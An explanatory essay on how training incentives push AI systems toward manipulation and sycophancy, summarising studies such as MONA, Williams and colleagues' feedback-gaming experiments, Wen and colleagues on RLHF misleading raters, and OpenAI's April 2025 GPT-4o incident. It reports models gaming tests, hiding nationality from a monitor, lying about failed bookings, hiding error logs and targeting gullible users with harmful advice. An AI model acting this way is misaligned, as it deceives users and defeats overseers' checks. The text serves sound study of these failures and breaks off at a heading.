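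*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) warns that the absence of an incentive to influence a variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. For example, a recommender with no incentive to change a reader's opinions may still have an incentive to change which accounts she follows. If it gets her to follow partisan accounts, her opinions may change too.

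### Leaving out the reward that flows through preferences

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn the diagram into a training method. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. Political opinions are an example, because it may be unethical for a designer to rank them. Their agent earns reward for the effects of its actions along every path except those through the delicate part. To calculate this reward, the designer picks a default action and values each alternative as though the delicate part had developed as it would have under the default.

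Suppose a news recommender can show a reader either an angry political column or a report about her town, and the report is the default. The graph now has one more path, which runs from the article through her return visits to her later clicks. She has a 30% chance of clicking on the column and a 50% chance of clicking on the report. After the column, she would return 10 times, and her new opinions would give her a 60% chance of clicking on the article she finds on each visit. After the report, she would return 12 times, with a 40% chance of clicking each time.

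| | Ordinary value in clicks | Path-specific value in clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Angry column | 0.3 + 10 × 0.6 = 6.3 | 0.3 + 10 × 0.4 = 4.3 |
| Local report | 0.5 + 12 × 0.4 = 5.3 | 0.5 + 12 × 0.4 = 5.3 |

An ordinary recommender shows the column. A path-specific recommender ignores the two clicks that come from her changed opinions, so it shows the report. Its objective still rewards bringing her back, because the designer did not treat her return visits as delicate.

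No experiment can measure the path-specific value over more than one step, because it would need a reader who had seen the column but held the opinions of someone who had seen the report. The designer therefore has to simulate such a reader. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to estimate how her opinions would have developed: simulate a trustworthy default policy, apply a rule of thumb for how opinions usually drift, or keep her opinions at their current values. The last option gives the same result as the predicted-clicks design.

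They tested all three on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built, and treated readers' interests as delicate. Each version slowed the drift in those interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and the simulated default policy did slightly better than the others. But the drift continued, because on this site even random recommendations changed readers' interests, and accurate ones changed them faster. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, rotating the learners among separate sites, reduced the drift at first by slowing learning. But it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift then became greater than in the untreated system.

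To use this method on real readers, a company would need the correct causal graph, a decision about which parts are delicate, a default, and a way to observe opinions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tried it only on the simulated site and on a toy problem with three possible actions, not on a language model.

### When there is an effect but no incentive

The path-specific recommender can still change the reader's opinions. If the angry column brought her back 14 times instead of 10, its path-specific value would rise to 0.3 + 14 × 0.4 = 5.9, and the recommender would show it. The column would shift her opinions just as far as if the system had chosen it for that purpose.

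In the toy problem, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and gets a reward of 10. A path-specific agent takes the long path and gets a reward of 1, because it gets no credit for moving the person. But if it sometimes acts at random and happens to knock the person into the river, it then deliberately takes the short path. Similarly, a recommender built on this principle would not try to make a reader partisan, but it would recommend partisan articles to her if she became partisan.

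Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore say that their method is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it much. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions, but add that stability could fail if the content that most interests a person would also radicalise her. The change in some X users' political attitudes may have been a side effect, and a similar shift could happen under a path-specific objective too.

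Carroll and colleagues define an influence incentive that is broader than the instrumental control incentive, because it includes preference changes that are side effects. For example, an assistant talks Derek into becoming a poet, and becoming one makes him dislike poetry. His later dislike cannot affect the assistant's reward, so the assistant has no instrumental control incentive over his preferences, but it changes them anyway. Removing the control incentive would stop a recommender from gaining reward by changing Bob's preferences, but it would not stop the assistant from changing Derek's.

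### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

The path-specific method depends on a model of how people's preferences change. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, avoid the need for one by dropping all later rewards from the objective. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method came from Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

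reward now + expected later rewards

whereas MONA maximises

reward now + approval now

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must give this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to make plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

In one test, an agent on a grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in. If blocking the camera with a second box takes, say, ten extra steps, the agent loses 0.1 but can then score twice, so ordinary training rewards blocking the camera. Under MONA, blocking the camera earns no immediate reward or approval, so the agent pushes in one box as intended.

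Farquhar and colleagues also trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two tasks with two steps each. In the first, it wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its tests earned reward for being correct but not for thoroughness. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so easy that bad code could pass them. It scored well on its own tests and badly on a hidden set. With MONA and the same rewards, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on the hidden ones. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected the training in subtle ways.

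In the other task, the model summarised a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality did not detect this. The model trained with MONA made about as many correct decisions as is possible without using nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinarily trained model still hid it, so the monitor probably did not cause the concealment.

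These results are evidence that MONA can prevent a language model from using one step to set up a reward in the next. They are weaker evidence about preferences, because neither task included a person whose preferences the model could change. Armstrong and colleagues tested their agents only on the small grid.

MONA also limits what a system can achieve. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol and which experts first took for a blunder. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move, because an overseer would not have approved of it in advance. They advised developers not to train the AI systems of early 2025 this way, partly for this reason and partly because they considered the risks from those systems to be limited. They also note that MONA removes only the training incentive, so a model that had acquired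 some goal of its own could still pursue it over many steps.

The protection depends heavily on how the overseer forms an opinion. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model later made, the agent soon learned to send that copy hidden signals about nationality. Approval based on a forecast can also cause trouble if the overseer predicts reward instead of judging whether the plan is good. An editor who approves articles based on how many clicks they will bring would approve the angry column because it turns readers into partisans.

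Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever approves its current action, for example by making them think it will turn out well. If an editor approves the articles, the recommender gains nothing by changing its readers' preferences, though it may still gain by misleading the editor. If a chatbot's user approves each message herself, a message that wins her over is rewarded immediately. MONA therefore does not prevent sycophancy, which needs only one step. Smaller steps help only to the extent that the overseer can judge each one accurately.

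Liang and colleagues propose to reduce sycophancy by showing raters a simulation of an answer's consequences before they judge it. Empty flattery would then be less likely to win approval. In the MONA paper, which cites this proposal, Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes lets the agent earn reward by arranging those outcomes, as it did with the loan summaries. They would instead keep approval independent of outcomes and give raters better tools for judging a single answer.

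## Training a chatbot on simulated users who can be manipulated

A chatbot that is rewarded only for the current conversation can still increase its reward by winning the user's approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. It learned to lie about failed bookings and to encourage drug use. When only 2% of the users rewarded harmful advice, the chatbot learned to recognise them and behaved normally with the rest.

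Training on user feedback appeals to companies because the feedback is free to collect, reflects customer satisfaction, and lets a chatbot adapt to individuals. But some feedback is gameable, meaning that a system can make it positive by harmful or deceptive means. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming". They avoid the older term "feedback tampering" because they think it better describes deeper and more lasting influence, such as changing the user's preferences. A chatbot that gets a thumbs-up by falsely confirming a booking has not changed the user's desire for a ticket.

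### Four settings

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 that had already been safety-trained. The researchers repeated the following steps until the chatbot's ratings stopped rising.

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, each with a new opening situation.
2. A second language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Out of 160 conversations, this gives ten of each.
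4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky optimization makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. It doesn't need two answers to the same prompt, so it suits the ratings that companies actually receive.

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated roughly 128,000 opening situations across 28 sub-environments, such as gambling and hotel reservations. Each conversation lasted one or two turns.

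| Setting | Sub-environments | Opening situations | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | 76,800 | Supporting a harmful wish | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking | 4 | 12,800 | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on actions | 8 | 25,600 | The user doing something risky and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
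| Political questions | 4 | 12,800 | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist considered taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. In the advice setting, a transplant patient wondered about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, and the chatbot said one dose probably wouldn't make much difference.

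Before training, the chatbot behaved well except in some cases in the advice setting. The algorithm could only choose among replies that the chatbot produced, so Williams and colleagues were surprised that the chatbot became harmful within a few rounds. They think the algorithm was good at picking up small differences that gave some acceptable replies higher ratings. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Training on conversations of up to ten steps didn't make the behaviour much worse, but the researchers attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to produce more effective manipulation.

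### Targeting 2% of users

In those runs, every user gave gameable feedback. This is plausible for bookings, because no user could see the failure, but less so for therapy, where many people would prefer a difficult truth to encouragement. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups, and only the gameable group rewarded harmful advice. Each opening situation included notes that the chatbot supposedly remembered about the user. These described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

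When 2% of the simulated users could be manipulated, the chatbot learned to give harmful advice to them and appropriate advice to the others. To illustrate this, Williams and colleagues gave it the same message from an independent and a gullible version of a user called Mateo, who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. The chatbot offered to help the independent Mateo explore the causes of his anger, but told the gullible one that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

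The post *Targeted manipulation and deception emerge when optimizing* reports that vulnerable users received almost the same amount of harmful advice whatever their share of the user population. It suggests that the number of examples matters more than the share, just as a language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up much less than 5% of its training data.

Targeting earns more than treating everyone alike because it avoids bad ratings from the majority. Suppose that a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. (These numbers are invented.) If the chatbot cannot tell users apart and 2% are gameable, harmful replies lower the average rating by 2.88 points. Now suppose that 90% of gameable users and 1% of the others reveal that they do whatever the chatbot suggests. Among the users who reveal this, the gameable share is

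(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 65%

so a harmful reply to them gains about 0.9 points on average. If 5% of the other users revealed the same thing, the gameable share would be only 27%, and a harmful reply would lose about 1.4 points. With these payoffs, targeting 2% of users is worthwhile only if the cue is more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else. If half of all users were gameable, any cue that was more common among them would do.

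This matters because Williams and colleagues tested less obvious cues only in populations where half the users were gameable:

- When they removed the notes but left fairly clear signs in the user's message, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
- When the signs were subtle, it struggled to tell users apart in one turn but had no trouble in two.
- When the only difference was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, it again learned faster. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful.
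- When the opening situations were identical, it had to work out the user's type from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

The experiments therefore show that a chatbot can target a very small group with an obvious cue, or a large group with a faint one, but not that it can target a very small group with a faint cue. The researchers used the notes partly to stand in for what a real chatbot could learn about someone over a very long conversation, which may be a lot.

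Williams and colleagues also asked a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, it recommended methamphetamine in 19 of 20 replies even though, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user. They warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so this is weak evidence of an intent to manipulate.

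### Why filters and tests failed

The researchers first tried mixing standard safety data into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In different versions, they gave it a general question about harm, a written list of principles or a five-point scale, and in one version they used the removed conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best everywhere, and the benefits did not add together when versions were combined.

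In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by training on the borderline ones that remained. The researchers suggest in their post that if slightly worse replies consistently get higher ratings than slightly better ones, the model may keep getting worse until its replies are worse than any in its training data. If they are right, a developer cannot make gameable feedback safe just by deleting the worst examples.

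In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but was worried about reading subtitles. After the booking system failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a short film before buying the pass. The judge often let such replies through, even though it could see the failed booking and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception. Such advice is harder to catch than a false confirmation, which the user will probably discover anyway.

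Standard tests also missed the targeted behaviour. One sycophancy test compares a model's answers to quiz questions with and without a hint about what the user believes. Another checks whether the model praises a poem or an argument more when the user likes it. A third measures how often the model produces toxic text. Training with 2% gameable users left the scores almost unchanged. On the quiz test, where a higher score means more sycophancy, the score was 0.14 before training and 0.13 afterwards. The prompts in these tests don't identify the user as gameable, so they didn't trigger the behaviour the chatbot showed with such users.

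Adding safety data made the tests even more misleading. A therapy chatbot trained this way scored only 0.06 on the quiz test but still encouraged harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues recommend examining conversations like those used in training, which outsiders usually cannot do. In the discussion of their post, they expected the tests to find much more sycophancy and toxicity if the prompts described the user as gullible.

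### From simulated users to real feedback

The experiment's main limitation is that no real users took part. The booking system always failed, and risky actions led to better ratings more reliably than they would in real life. In three of the four settings, the simulated user was Llama, the same model the researchers were training, so the chatbot may have learned to get good ratings from Llama rather than from people.

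Williams and colleagues reply that repeatedly deploying such chatbots to real users would be expensive and perhaps unethical, and that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not how often it does. They also argue that the simulated feedback only has to be realistic for a small minority of users, because training can target that minority. Some people plausibly do reward a chatbot for encouraging a bad habit, but the reply works only if a company also trains directly on those people's ratings and the chatbot can identify them.

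Evidence from a newer chatbot shows that real thumbs-up ratings can be gamed, though it doesn't replicate the targeting experiment. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how the developers of a chatbot in public use trained models to predict users' thumbs-up. The predictions agreed well with the developers' usual reward model, but the developers judged them unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users often rated the final answer but not the clarifying question before it, which favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. Some uses, such as romantic role-play, had a different ratio of positive to negative ratings from others, so a model could predict the rating by recognising the type of conversation instead of judging its quality. The developers used the predictions only as an additional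 score for ranking candidate answers.

Paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge its answer and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues therefore regard experiments with real paid raters as a conservative guide to how much a model could exploit users.

### How RLHF misled real raters

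In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. They then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training, without telling them which were which.

For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to choose between two answers and could see the passage and the model's argument. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The researchers never told the models to deceive anyone. They trained the question-answering model once with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments, and once with a general reward model trained on choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest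 tests of each program, which resembles how the students checked programs.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

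The models' answers were hardly more accurate than before. With the specific reward model, people judging the answers to questions did worse than chance.

The question-answering model had learned to invent more convincing evidence, pick misleading quotations and keep its arguments consistent, whereas its earlier arguments had sometimes begun by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student had written but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

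The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the faulty reward caused the problem. A detector that reads a model's internal activity had worked well on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on these programs.

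The raters in this experiment earned more for correct judgements, so they had the same reason to want the right answer throughout. They approved more wrong answers after the model was trained because it had changed what they believed, while their preferences stayed the same. The study is strong evidence that ordinary RLHF can have this effect on real people, although the models were small, the time limits were tight and the raters judged only correctness.

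### When raters see only part of what happened

The users in the booking setting also could not see the error message. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem, called partial observability, in theory. In one example, an agent installs software while the rater reads only a log. The agent can discard its error messages before they reach the log, so a rater who sees an empty log must guess whether the agent hid an error or did nothing.

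With some invented numbers, it is easy to see why the agent would hide its errors. Suppose that a successful installation is worth 5 to the rater, an error is worth −5 and doing nothing is worth 0. The attempt succeeds half the time. If the agent shows its errors, its average rating is 0. If it hides them, the rater sees an empty log after each failure. If she thinks there is a probability p that an empty log hides an error, the average rating is

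0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−5p) = 2.5 − 2.5p

With p = 0.2, hiding errors earns the agent 2 points, though it doesn't make the installation more likely to succeed. The agent gains from hiding errors unless p is 1, meaning the rater treats every empty log as a failure. But then she would also give −5 to an honest agent that had done nothing. Telling raters to be suspicious is therefore a poor substitute for showing them the error messages.

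### Feedback after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters simulated consequences, and tests this by training chatbots that advise people on products, restaurants and courses. In ordinary RLHF, the rater must predict how a recommendation will turn out, and the chatbot can make that prediction too optimistic. With hindsight simulation, a simulated user acts on the advice and another model generates the outcome before the rater compares the answers. The model generating outcomes may be inaccurate, but if it isn't given the conversation, the chatbot cannot influence its errors.

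The researchers measured the true utility of each purchase. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product that lacks a required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when a suitable product was available for $1,200 scores 0.8.

In simulations with Llama-2-7B, training on immediate feedback produced a rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. The chatbot had learned, for instance, to say that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. Training with simulated hindsight lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised the utility to 0.18. When the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes, the utility was still positive, at 0.12.

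Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, who shopped for products whose features they could not see. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirements. Those who had bought a product could then return it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
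| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots seemed equally good until people learned what they had bought. This is encouraging evidence from real users, but only about how the finished chatbots performed. The feedback used to train both came from a language model, not from people. The shopping task was also unusually easy to judge in hindsight, since whether a television has 8K resolution is a simple matter of fact.

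Hindsight helps only if it extends far enough. Liang and colleagues prove that when the rater sees N further steps, her estimate of the difference in utility between two chatbots is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is how much each step counts compared with the one before. If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the possible error is about 3.1 with ten steps of hindsight and 0.05 with fifty. The transplant patient in the experiment by Williams and colleagues also gave feedback after acting on the advice. He reported that he had skipped his medication and felt free, because any damage to the organ would come later.

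The proof also assumes that the person's preferences stay fixed. Hindsight can correct a false belief about a television, because the buyer still wants what she wanted before. But if a chatbot has persuaded someone to enjoy gambling, he may look back on his losses and still give the chatbot a thumbs-up. Hindsight feedback then has the same flaw as the final-reward objective that converts Bob.

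## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and how training amplifies agreement

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. Part of the update's training reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training on the same kind of feedback had previously led a small chatbot to manipulate simulated users. OpenAI's explanation of the flattery is tentative, but a theorem by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia shows how raters' modest preference for agreement can become a much stronger tendency to agree in the trained model.

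### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the incident. The company began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication.

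By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. The change reduced the problem quickly because it required no retraining. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. Its developers decide how much weight each signal gets. An update also combines many smaller changes that the developers have tested separately. The April 2025 update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One of the changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

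OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and so probably amplified the shift. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user also made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI has no evidence that memory does so broadly. The company calls this an "early assessment". Its post doesn't give the weights of the signals or results for versions with one change left out, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

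It is also unclear how new the signal was. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had listed thumbs ratings among the signals it used to shape its models, and said that this update had relied too much on short-term feedback. Its later post described the ratings as an additional reward signal that the update introduced. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had apparently not used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI may previously have used them differently, for instance to choose training examples.

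### Why OpenAI released it

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. The automated results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some staff said its behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style.

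OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. But the release process included no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users, whereas this model could harm well-meaning users by agreeing with them. OpenAI released the update on the strength of favourable metrics, despite a few people's misgivings, and later called this "the wrong call".

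The A/B test was a poor check on this update. It used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured the same approval that OpenAI had trained the model to win. A model that has learned to flatter people for a thumbs-up should do well on such a test. A short test would also miss later disappointment, like that of the shoppers who rated two chatbots equally until they learned what they had bought.

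Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust its test results over its testers' judgment. OpenAI has since promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy tests to the release process. It also plans to let some users try early versions and to announce even small updates. Giving testers more authority would have helped in this case only if OpenAI had acted on their vague sense that something was off.

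### Measuring sycophancy before the incident

By April 2025, researchers had been measuring sycophancy for more than two years. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, found that models trained with RLHF were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer than models without that training, and that larger models did so more than smaller ones. Both results were awkward for developers, who use RLHF to make models behave better and usually expect larger models to make fewer mistakes.

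*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues, tested five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and found four kinds of sycophancy in them:

- praising a text more when the user claimed to have written it
- abandoning a correct answer when the user asked "are you sure?"
- leaning towards an answer the user had hinted at
- repeating the user's own mistakes

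Sharma and colleagues also examined the human comparisons that Anthropic used for training. Shapira and colleagues report that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. In the same year, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind reduced sycophancy by training models on artificial examples in which the assistant disagrees with a mistaken user.

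Later tests covered more situations, but their headline figures are easy to misread. SycEval (2025) reported a sycophancy rate of 58% for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on mathematical and medical questions, but this includes cases in which a model changed a wrong answer to a right one under pressure. ELEPHANT (2025) measures "social sycophancy", such as accepting a user's one-sided account of a quarrel. In these cases there is often no correct answer to compare the model's response with.

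These studies showed that sycophancy often increases after RLHF. Shapira and colleagues argue that the studies did not separate the possible causes, which include the learned reward, the algorithm that optimises it, and the interaction between the two.

### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues consider a user whose message expresses a false belief. Every answer either agrees with the belief (A = 1) or corrects it (A = 0). Since ideal RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β the strength of training, they can calculate exactly how much training changes the rate of agreement:

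change in agreement = covariance of A and e^(βr) / average of e^(βr)

Both quantities are calculated over the base model's answers, before RLHF. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have a higher e^(βr) than corrections. The average is always positive, so training increases agreement exactly when the covariance is positive. The theorem also holds for any other behaviour that a researcher can score, such as rudeness or bullet point use.

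Suppose the base model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and that all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections another. If agreeing earns 0.5 more than correcting and β = 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.7, raising them from 0.43 to 1.16. The trained model then agrees about 54% of the time. If agreeing earns 0.5 less, training divides the odds by 2.7, and the model agrees about 14% of the time.

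The size of the change also depends on how often the base model agrees already. If p is this share, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over agreeing answers and corrections, then

change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / average of e^(βr)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.21 when p = 30% and about 0.01 when p = 1%. In the second case, the same reward advantage raises agreement from 1% to only 2.7%. Training therefore has little agreement to amplify when the base model knows the answer and rarely follows the user's hint.

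The same arithmetic shows how a new reward signal could undo the effect of an old one. Suppose a primary signal scores agreeing answers 0.5 points lower than corrections, user ratings score them 1.5 points higher, and the developer trains on a weighted average of the two. These numbers are invented, and the base model and β are the same as before.

| Weight on user ratings | Reward advantage of agreeing | Trained model agrees |
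|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.5 | 14% |
| 10% | −0.3 | 19% |
| 25% | 0 | 30% |
| 50% | +0.5 | 54% |

Several changes could also produce this result together, even if each had passed its own test. Suppose the reward for agreeing starts at −0.5 and three changes each add a third of a point. Any one of them alone would raise agreement from 14% to 23%, still below the base model's rate, but all three together would raise it to 54%. This would fit OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial individually, but the company has not published the measurements needed to check this explanation.

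When training is light, β is small and e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between the two averages the mean reward gap.

Stronger training can make agreement more common even when agreeing answers have a lower average reward than corrections, if a few of them have very high rewards. Suppose every correction earns 1 point, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth, an especially charming piece of flattery, earns 5. Agreeing answers then average 0.5 points, half as much as corrections. With weak training (β = 0.2), agreement falls from 30% to 29%. With stronger training (β = 1), it rises to 71%, because the charming answer becomes far more common. A developer who checks only average rewards, or only a lightly trained model, could miss this rise.

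### From raters' choices to the reward

The theorem describes how optimisation acts on a reward gap, which comes from the raters' choices. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can create the gap, because a choice between two agreeing answers doesn't show whether a rater prefers agreement. For each of these comparisons, Shapira and colleagues take the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, and average the results. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters perfectly, this average equals the mean reward gap.

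A gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing answer about 62% of the time. In the example, this moderate bias raised the model's agreement with a false belief from 30% to 54%.

However, raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without producing a gap in its favour. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are tactful and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so blatant that they lose 99% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of mixed comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, and light training would make the model agree less. When the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters only roughly, positive average log-odds guarantee a positive gap only if they exceed a margin that grows with the error in the fit.

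Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder or more supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief. They may also share the user's misconception and think the agreeing answer is correct. Either way, the bias is towards whatever the user has said. It can therefore affect how raters judge replies to users on both sides of a political debate, and a data set with equal numbers of messages from each side would not remove it.

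If shared misconceptions are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF with such raters produces more sycophantic models than RLHF with independent raters. InstructGPT's contractors mostly rated answers to other people's prompts, but the additional reward signal in OpenAI's update came from ChatGPT users, who rate answers to their own prompts when they click thumbs-up. The incident does not test the conjecture, because OpenAI changed several other things in the same update.

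### How often rewards favour agreement

To find out how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. They took the prompts from Sharma and colleagues' published test set. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question, and in others the user challenges the model's answer and asks whether it is sure.

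For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then compared the average rewards of the two groups. The supportive answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so a larger model did not solve the problem.

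The figure is substantial, but it also means the reward favoured correction on most prompts. Part of it may reflect a preference for style, because answers written to support a user are probably warmer and more confident, and the researchers did not control for length or emotional tone. Some prompts also contain no false belief. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue.

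The researchers then checked whether the gaps predict the effects of optimisation. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger N means stronger optimisation. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The same language model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

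The best-of-N results are good evidence for the mechanism because the same procedure pushed behaviour in opposite directions, depending on the measured gap. They are weaker evidence about commercial chatbots, whose developers may use larger private reward models and several signals at once. The theorem also assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation.

### A penalty for agreeing

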